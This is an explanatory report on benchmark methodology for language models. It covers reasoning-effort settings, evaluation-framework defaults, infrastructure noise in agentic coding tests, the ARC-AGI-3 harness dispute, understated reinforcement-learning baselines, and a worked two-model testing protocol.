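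The effect of effort also depends on the model. Digital Applied (2026) summarises results on Diamond, the harder subset of FrontierCode, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed between 5% and 6% at every level. Fable 5's lead grew from about 6 points at low effort to 25 at max.

The highest effort level doesn't always give the best score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a test by Vals.ai, an evaluation company, in which Opus 5 scored 76.7%, 82%, 89.8%, 88.3% and 88.4% on programming tasks as effort rose from low to max. The small drop after high effort could be chance, but the extra tokens didn't raise the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes a correction saying that the model did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not at max as first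 reported.

Published comparisons often mix effort levels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page shows each model at its highest available effort unless labeled otherwise. The page gives these results on FrontierCode 2.0.

| Model | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | xhigh | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | highest available | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | highest available | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 41.1% |
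| Claude Fable 5.1 | xhigh | 32.4% |

The labels are good practice, but the table doesn't show whether medium was Gemini's best level or whether more effort would have put it ahead of Astra, which leads by only 1.7 points.

### Equal labels, equal tokens or equal cost

Running every model at "medium" effort may not be fair, because each developer decides what "medium" means. In an earlier version of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at max. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, used 12 million at medium, fewer than Fable 5.1 used at low.

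Testers could instead compare models at the same number of tokens or the same cost. The two methods can give different winners. Suppose model M costs $20 per million output tokens, model N costs $5, and the prompt costs nothing.

| Effort | M: tokens per task | M: cost | M: score | N: tokens per task | N: cost | N: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | $0.20 | 50 | 20,000 | $0.10 | 54 |
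| Medium | 20,000 | $0.40 | 58 | 40,000 | $0.20 | 60 |
| High | 40,000 | $0.80 | 62 | 80,000 | $0.40 | 64 |

| Basis of comparison | M | N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label (medium) | 58 | 60 | N leads by 2 |
| Same tokens (40,000) | 62 | 60 | M leads by 2 |
| Same cost ($0.40) | 58 | 64 | N leads by 6 |

Giving every model the same token limit suits research on how efficiently models reason, especially when the models are the same size and share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). With different tokenizers, the same number of tokens can cover different amounts of text, and a large model does more computation per token than a small one.

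Comparing models at equal cost is most useful for someone choosing which one to buy, but prices can change when the model doesn't. Artificial Analysis estimates that Anthropic's price cut for reusing stored input saved about $1.40 per task on Fable 5.1. Cost also depends on how many steps a task takes. GPT-6 Astra cost more at low effort than at max on ARC-AGI-3's interactive puzzles in one of the set-ups listed in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

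Models with the same score can differ widely in token use and cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that both models scored 53 at max effort on the then-current index. Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and cost $3.26, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and cost $7.63.

The simplest solution is to publish the score, tokens and cost at every effort level, so that readers can choose their own basis for comparison. Sometimes the models rank in the same order on every basis. On version 5.0 of the index, Astra at medium effort scores higher than Fable 5.1 at any level, and Astra at max costs $6.24 per task, compared with $10.85 for Fable 5.1 at xhigh.

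### What evaluation frameworks decide by default

An evaluation framework is software that loads the questions, builds the prompts, calls the model and marks the responses. Three common ones are Hugging Face's lighteval, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and lm-evaluation-harness, which Biderman and colleagues maintain. Each has built-in settings for these steps that a tester may never see.

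In lm-evaluation-harness, a file for each benchmark sets the number of solved examples, the decoding settings and the rules for extracting answers. Its standard GSM8K task has long used greedy decoding and five solved examples, so testers have to override the number of examples to get a zero-shot score. The task also ends a response when the text "Question:" appears, which could cut off a reasoning model that restates the problem. The harness applies a chat template only on request. If a task doesn't set its own token limit, the harness has traditionally used 256, which is far too few for a reasoning model.

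Lighteval's task definitions likewise set the prompt, the maximum response length and the scoring method. Inspect divides a test into a dataset, a solver that calls the model and a scorer that scores the result. It generates one response per question unless the tester asks for more. If the tester doesn't set a temperature or token limit, the defaults depend on the model and its provider, so the same script can test two models under different settings.

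Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed 21 models, whose developers tested them with a total of seven named software packages. Four models' scores came from custom code, and four had no named framework. To measure the effect of the software, the researchers ran two models on AIME 2024 in two frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, with the same hardware, decoding settings and three random seeds.

| Model | lighteval | evalchemy |
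|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| s1.1-7B | 22.2 | 17.7 |

With 30 questions and three seeds, each score comes from 90 responses. The 4.5-point gap for s1.1 is the difference between 20 correct answers and 16. In the team's later tests, the model's score had a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs, so the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The gap is 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance. The researchers say the choice of framework generally changes scores by 1 to 2 points, enough to reorder models with similar scores.

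To find the cause of such a gap, testers can save the exact prompts and responses from each framework and mark all the responses with both verifiers. If the verifiers give the same response different marks, the gap comes from the verifiers. If the marks match, the gap must come from differences in the prompts, limits or engines, or from chance variation in the generated text.

Differences can be much larger on agentic tests, where a model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a command line. The software around the model, called a harness, also determines which tools the model gets, how much of its earlier work it can see and when it must stop. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found that Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. A gap of 23 points is too large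 to be ordinary variation between runs, so the benchmark's version, the harness or the scoring probably differed.

### Infrastructure noise in coding-agent tests

The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which runs each task in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends how much of each a task should get. Anthropic's system stopped any container that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly. The official leaderboard's system was more lenient, and Anthropic's scores didn't match the leaderboard's.

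Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no cap. The Claude model, harness and tasks stayed the same.

| Resources | Tasks that failed through infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 5.8% | baseline |
| Up to 3 times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

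Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. It didn't clearly raise the success rate, because most agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping agents solve tasks. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing many Python packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, but a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

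The limit therefore affects which answers score well, and can favour one model's habits over another's. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction in several of its own models, but it hadn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

A second experiment used ten attempts at each of 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real software. Scores rose steadily with memory, but raising memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points. If each memory setting had 2,270 attempts and $p(1-p)$ averaged about 0.1, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.9 points, so this result is much weaker evidence than the 6-point gap.

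Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two numbers for each task, a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system stops the container. Testers should set the gap between them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic tests unless the configurations are documented and match.

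Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble with this limit, using 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The testers hadn't switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, so responses were still cut off despite the better infrastructure.

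### What carries over to single-response tests

The model answers AIME and GPQA questions without using a container, so container memory can't change its answers, and the 6-point effect and the 3-point rule don't apply. In single-response coding tests, the model writes its program before the sandbox runs it, so the model can't adapt it to the resources available. But a tight memory or time limit can still make a correct program fail, as happened with SciCode.

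Time limits on API requests can distort comparisons between reasoning effort settings. GPT-6 Astra takes about 3 seconds to begin its answer at low effort and 200 seconds at max, according to Artificial Analysis. Test software that times out after two minutes could lose many responses at max and almost none at low, making extra effort look harmful. Anthropic has also noticed success rates changing with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it hasn't measured the effect formally.

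Testers need to record truncated responses and failed requests separately from wrong answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, distinguishes responses that used all 32,768 tokens without giving an answer from requests that returned nothing. A tester can fairly repeat a request that failed because of a network fault. Retrying after a truncated response gives the model a second attempt, so the truncated response should count as a failure unless every model gets the same retries.

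Leaving out questions that failed to run can also change a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 334 of the 477, its published score would be 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

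## The same settings for every model, or the best settings for each

Testers can compare models fairly in two ways. They can run every model with the same prompt, sampling settings and limits, or they can choose settings for each model so that all have an equal chance to perform well. The two approaches can rank models differently when a setting suits one model and harms another. For example, temperature 0 can work well for one model but make some reasoning models loop.

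### Identical conditions or an equal chance

Using the same settings for every model makes it hard for testers to favour one. They choose one set-up before seeing any scores, so they can't spend a week improving one model's prompt and an hour on another's. Other laboratories can also copy the set-up easily.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a further reason for using the same settings for every model. Its benchmark consists of puzzle games in which a model sees a grid of coloured cells, chooses an action each turn and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. In early testing, outside researchers built harnesses while looking at three of the games. On a game outside those three, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the score stayed at 0.0%. The paper concludes that such harnesses aren't a useful way to measure general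 ability, and every model was given the same short system prompt and no tools. The evidence for that conclusion is mixed, because the harness did work on at least one new game.

The main objection to using the same settings for every model is that they may suit one model better than the others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% on MATH-500 with DeepSeek's R1 template, so a tester who used that template for every model would have learned nothing about Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematical ability.

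Giving each model suitable settings avoids this problem. It is also closer to how people use models, since many follow the developer's advice or keep the defaults.

But tuning can exaggerate a model's ability, and testers may tune some models more than others. Suppose scores on a 30-question test typically vary by 5 points from run to run. If a developer reports the best score from 20 equally good configurations of its own model but runs a rival's model only once, its own model gets an advantage of about 9 points. Even a scrupulous developer knows its own model best, so giving each model the same number of attempts doesn't guarantee equally good settings.

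### The Network's guidance and NIST's draft

Under the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, testers should always mark every model's responses with the same criteria and graders, because otherwise differences in marking could cause a gap in scores. How far they should standardise generation depends on the purpose of the test.

For example, a company that has written the prompt for its product should give that exact prompt to every candidate model. A government institute that wants to know the most a model can do in a dangerous field should try several prompts, since a low score from an unsuitable one would be falsely reassuring. The Network also advises making test conditions resemble the conditions of use, which may differ from both of these setups.

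This position is sensible, but it doesn't settle every case. A public leaderboard has readers with different purposes, so a single column of scores can't suit them all. The guidance also tells testers to document and justify their temperature and top-p, but gives no rule for comparisons in which one model doesn't accept those settings. Its general principle suggests that a tester comparing what models can do should let that model use its defaults, while a tester studying the effect of temperature has to leave that model out.

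The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US standards agency about the same kind of automated test. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its page *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The document still appears to be a draft, because the Network cites the January version and the responsible centre's news list on NIST's site showed no final version in early December 2026. The list is weak evidence, however, because it doesn't show the January draft either.

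The two documents largely agree. According to Princeton University's comment, the NIST draft has four principles for designing a protocol: comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside the test), cost control and performance optimisation. The Network adopts the first three as principles and makes performance optimisation a separate stage of experiments, which it calls capability elicitation. Its instructions for that stage are for outside testers who use existing benchmarks.

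Researchers at Princeton University object that the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they used five per task in their own study of 14 models. The draft's approach is reasonable for an average score on a large benchmark, because more questions can substitute for more runs. But the researchers are mainly concerned with whether a model succeeds consistently on the same task, and measuring that requires running each task more than once.

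Another criticism is that fair settings don't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups signed the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which draws on the alliance's test of whether language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending homes. The alliance found that the most consequential decision was what to measure. When it read the raw data, it also found that some prompt templates had failed, which its automatic scoring had missed. The groups ask NIST to require tests for discrimination in sensitive fields. These two comments may not be typical, since NIST doesn't plan to publish the ones it received.

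### Tuning on separate questions

Testers who adjust settings should do so on different questions from the ones they use for the final score. The Network calls tuning on the scored questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation, and suggests dividing a benchmark into three parts:

- an exploratory set of 2 to 5 questions, for trying things by hand and reading the responses
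- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which testers don't look at until they have fixed the settings

The split is expensive on a small benchmark. The table shows the standard error of a 50% score with one response per question.

| Benchmark | All questions | Standard error | Questions left after the split | Standard error |
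|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 points | 6 to 9 | 17 to 20 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 points | 40 to 59 | 6.5 to 7.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.2 points | 100 to 150 | 4.1 to 5.0 points |

With six AIME questions left, the difference between two models would pass the usual significance threshold only if one got all six right and the other got all six wrong.

The Network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of questions matters more. For a 30-question contest, tuning on earlier contests makes more sense, since it leaves all 30 questions for the score. A model may have memorised some of the older problems, but they can still reveal a wrong template or an answer format that the verifier can't read. Because a model may solve familiar problems in fewer tokens, testers should set the token limit well above what those problems need.

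If no similar questions exist, testers can divide the 30 questions into five groups of six. They tune on four groups, score the fifth, and repeat until they have scored every group. No question influences the settings used to score it. This method uses all 30 questions but requires five rounds of tuning. Because the rounds may select different settings, the result measures the tuning procedure more than any one configuration.

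The Network suggests using the exploratory set to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores, in case a faulty engine or provider has degraded the model, but five questions are too few for this. A properly working model that solves 80% of questions gets three or fewer out of five right about a quarter of the time. The exploratory set can expose a broken template, but testers need the tuning set to detect a loss of 10 points.

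All three parts protect only against overfitting to particular questions. They don't ensure that each model gets the same amount of tuning, so testers also need to set a tuning budget in advance and publish the configurations they rejected.

### Two settings and a tripled ARC-AGI-3 score

In July 2026, ARC-AGI-3's uniform set-up led to a dispute with OpenAI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% with two settings changed, while generating only a sixth as many output tokens. The scores measure how efficiently a model plays compared with people, not the share of games it wins. A level that takes the model ten times as many actions as the human baseline earns only 1% credit.

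The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the private reasoning between turns and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. The company argues that these settings measure the model more accurately because it trains its models this way and uses both settings in its products.

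OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and it doesn't report how much each setting contributed. It also changed the limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, though it says the two are close because most of the text is grids, with about one token per character. Even so, the explanation is plausible, because a player who forgets every plan after each move will need more moves.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. That comparison doesn't establish which model is better, because OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, while Opus 5's appears to be a leaderboard score from the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games with the official harness. Nobody can convert a score on one set into a score on the other. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier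 than its private ones, whereas its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

The organisers first defended their standard set-up as the basis for fair comparison. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, then said that general API settings available to every customer were acceptable, but that harnesses built for the benchmark were still not allowed. According to The Decoder, he accepted that this could create "a potential parity issue" between providers, but thought it tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

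When ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The scores below are for the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
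|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

ARC Prize's summary compares the best score from each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort levels. At max effort on both, the gap is 36 points. Each score comes from a single run under ARC Prize's policy, so small differences within a column mean little, but chance can't explain gaps of this size.

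The choice of harness also changes how much reasoning effort appears to matter. With the Standard harness, raising effort from low to max adds 45 points. With the Provider Adapter harness, effort hardly matters because the model is already close to the maximum score. A provider-neutral harness can therefore affect models very unevenly, because a model that relies on its private reasoning from earlier turns loses more than one that writes everything useful in its notes.

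ARC Prize now plans to report both results, clearly labelled, which is the best solution for a public leaderboard. The Standard score shows how models compare under one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter score shows what a customer can get from each model. Ranking one model's Provider Adapter score against another's Standard score would show neither.

### Understated baselines in reinforcement-learning papers

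Identical settings can also mislead when researchers compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. If they test both versions with the training prompt, only the trained version has been trained on that prompt's answer format, and part of the gain may come from learning the format.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this criticism in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and compared each paper's score for the original model with scores from the model's developer or from standardised tests. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the original model than they should have. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original did when properly tested.

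*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500 even when the training rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. It reported a starting score of about 49% for the model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. The table adds each published gain to 49% and compares the result with 64.3%.

| What the training rewarded | Published gain | Implied final score | Gain over 64.3% |
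|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | about 78% | about 14 points |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 points | about 76% | about 11 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points | about 74% | about 9 points |
| Correct answers to a single question | 24.4 points | about 73% | about 9 points |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 points | about 70% | about 6 points |
| The required answer format | 16.4 points | about 65% | about 1 point |

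The higher baseline removes most of the surprising gain from random rewards. It also halves the gain from correct answers, which is still large. The prompt could explain the low starting score. In Liu and colleagues' template experiment, this model scored 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 69.0% with no template. Against a baseline of 69.0%, random rewards would have added only about 1 point.

Critics of the analysis replied that 49% was believable because Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% with four solved examples. However, that figure is for the full MATH test, not the 500-question subset, MATH-500. The papers *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Absolute Zero* report 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500.

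A more serious objection is that the last column of the table mixes two set-ups. The original model's 64.3% comes from a better test, but the trained models' scores come from the papers' own tests. If the better test also added 15 points to the trained models' scores, the published gains would be right. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and didn't retest the trained models, so their analysis shows that the evidence for the gains is weak but doesn't show that the gains are false.

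Researchers could settle this with four runs, testing the original and the trained model under both the paper's settings and the better ones. If the trained model gained about 20 points under both, training would have improved more than the format of its answers. If it gained 20 points under the paper's settings but only 2 under the better ones, a different prompt could have achieved most of the improvement without any training. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained weights and the response to every question, which would let others run this check.

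Some of the surprising results may still be real for certain models. *Spurious Rewards* reports that the gains from spurious rewards often failed to appear with Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such conflicting conclusions to how well a model already fits the task. Whether or not the gains are real, evaluators should choose prompts, temperature and answer extraction as carefully for the original model as for the trained one.

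### A worked protocol for two models

Suppose a tester wants to know which of two reasoning models solves more new contest mathematics problems on a single attempt, when each has a good chance to succeed. One has open weights, and its developer recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The other is available only through an API that accepts neither setting. The tester writes the protocol below in a dated file before running anything.

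| Part | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 120 problems from contests held after both models' training data end | Memorised answers are unlikely, and one AIME has too few questions |
| Tuning questions | 40 problems from older contests | All 120 new problems remain available for the score |
| Prompt | No solved examples, the same question and boxed-answer instruction, and each model's own chat template | Both models get the same task in a layout they know |
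| Decoding | The recommended settings for the open model, and no sampling settings in requests to the API model | Neither model runs in a way its developer advises against |
| Reasoning effort | The highest level for the API model, thinking mode on for the open model | The question is what the models can do, whatever the cost |
| Samples | 8 per question from each model, with a different seed each time where possible | A single sample is too noisy |
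| Token limit | 64,000 for both, or higher if more than 1% of tuning responses reach it | The limit shouldn't decide the result |
| Failed requests | Up to three retries after a network fault, none after a truncated response or a refusal | A network fault isn't the model's mistake, and extra attempts would raise its score |
| Marking | Math-Verify and a model grader from a third company, both on every response | Each can catch errors that the other makes |
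| Statistic | Pass@1 averaged over the 8 samples, and the paired difference with a 95% interval | It matches a single attempt and cancels much of the luck in the choice of questions |

Running the open model greedily would mean comparing its single fixed response to each question with the API model's average success rate. Setting the open model to temperature 1.0, because the API model probably uses that value, wouldn't make the two equally random. At the same temperature, a model with flat probabilities gives varied responses, while one with sharp probabilities gives nearly identical ones. The tester can still run the open model at 1.0 as a secondary test. If the same model leads in both tests, the choice of temperature didn't determine which one ranked higher.

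#### Tuning and checking the set-up

Each model gets the same tuning budget of 480 responses, enough to try three wordings of the instruction with four samples per wording on each of the 40 older problems. Random sampling alone gives the difference between two wordings a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the tester keeps the shared wording for each model unless another wording scores at least 10 points higher for that model. With this threshold, the tester will catch an instruction that seriously confuses a model and ignore small differences.

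The tester also has to check that the open model is running properly, by comparing its score on a past AIME with a precise published score at the same settings. With eight samples per question, the average score has a standard error of about 2.6 points for those questions. If the two scores differ by more than about 5 points, the tester looks for a cause before continuing, starting with the exact tokens the engine receives.

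#### Number of samples

With 120 questions and one response to each, the true difference would have to be about 16 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it, using the planning formula and assumptions from the section on sample sizes. Eight samples per question reduce this to about 9 points, and 16 samples only to about 8, so it is reasonable to stop at eight, or 960 responses per model.

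The tester sends the API requests over several days because traffic and provider changes can affect the responses. The tester also alternates requests between the two models, so that an interruption doesn't leave one model with answers to only the easier contests.

#### Auditing the verifier

Before marking any responses, the tester runs all 120 reference answers through the verifier and fixes any fault that a rejection reveals. Both checkers then mark all 1,920 responses, and a person settles every disagreement without knowing which model wrote the response.

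For each model, the same person reads 100 randomly chosen responses on which the checkers agreed. Even if none of the 100 contains an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the audit reveals a faulty rule, the tester corrects it and marks every response again, because correcting only the responses that someone happened to read could favour one model.

#### Reporting the result

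Suppose the API model averages 71.0% on 120 questions and the open model 63.0%. If the difference between their average marks on each question has a standard deviation of 35 points across the questions, the standard error of the 8-point lead is 35/√120, or 3.2 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 14.3 points, so the API model probably does better on problems like these, though its advantage could be small. With a lead of 4 points, the interval would run from −2.3 to 10.3, and the tester should report that the test didn't show which model is better.

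The tester labels both scores "pass@1, mean of 8 samples" and gives the open model's temperature and top-p. For the API model, the label says "provider's default sampling, not adjustable". Writing "temperature 1.0" would present a guess as a setting. The published record should also include:

- the exact model names, test dates, prompts and complete API requests, with the engine version and number format for the open model, so that others can repeat the test
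- the protocol file and every configuration tried during tuning, so that readers can see whether both models got the same effort
- the responses and the marks for each question, so that others can check the marking and calculate paired differences with other models
- the number of truncated responses, refusals and failed requests for each model, since any of these can lower a score without a wrong answer
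- the verifier's code, the grader's prompt and version, and the errors found for each model
- the tokens used and the cost per question, because a customer may prefer the cheaper model despite an 8-point deficit
- the secondary results, including the open model's score at temperature 1.0 and the API model's score at its default effort
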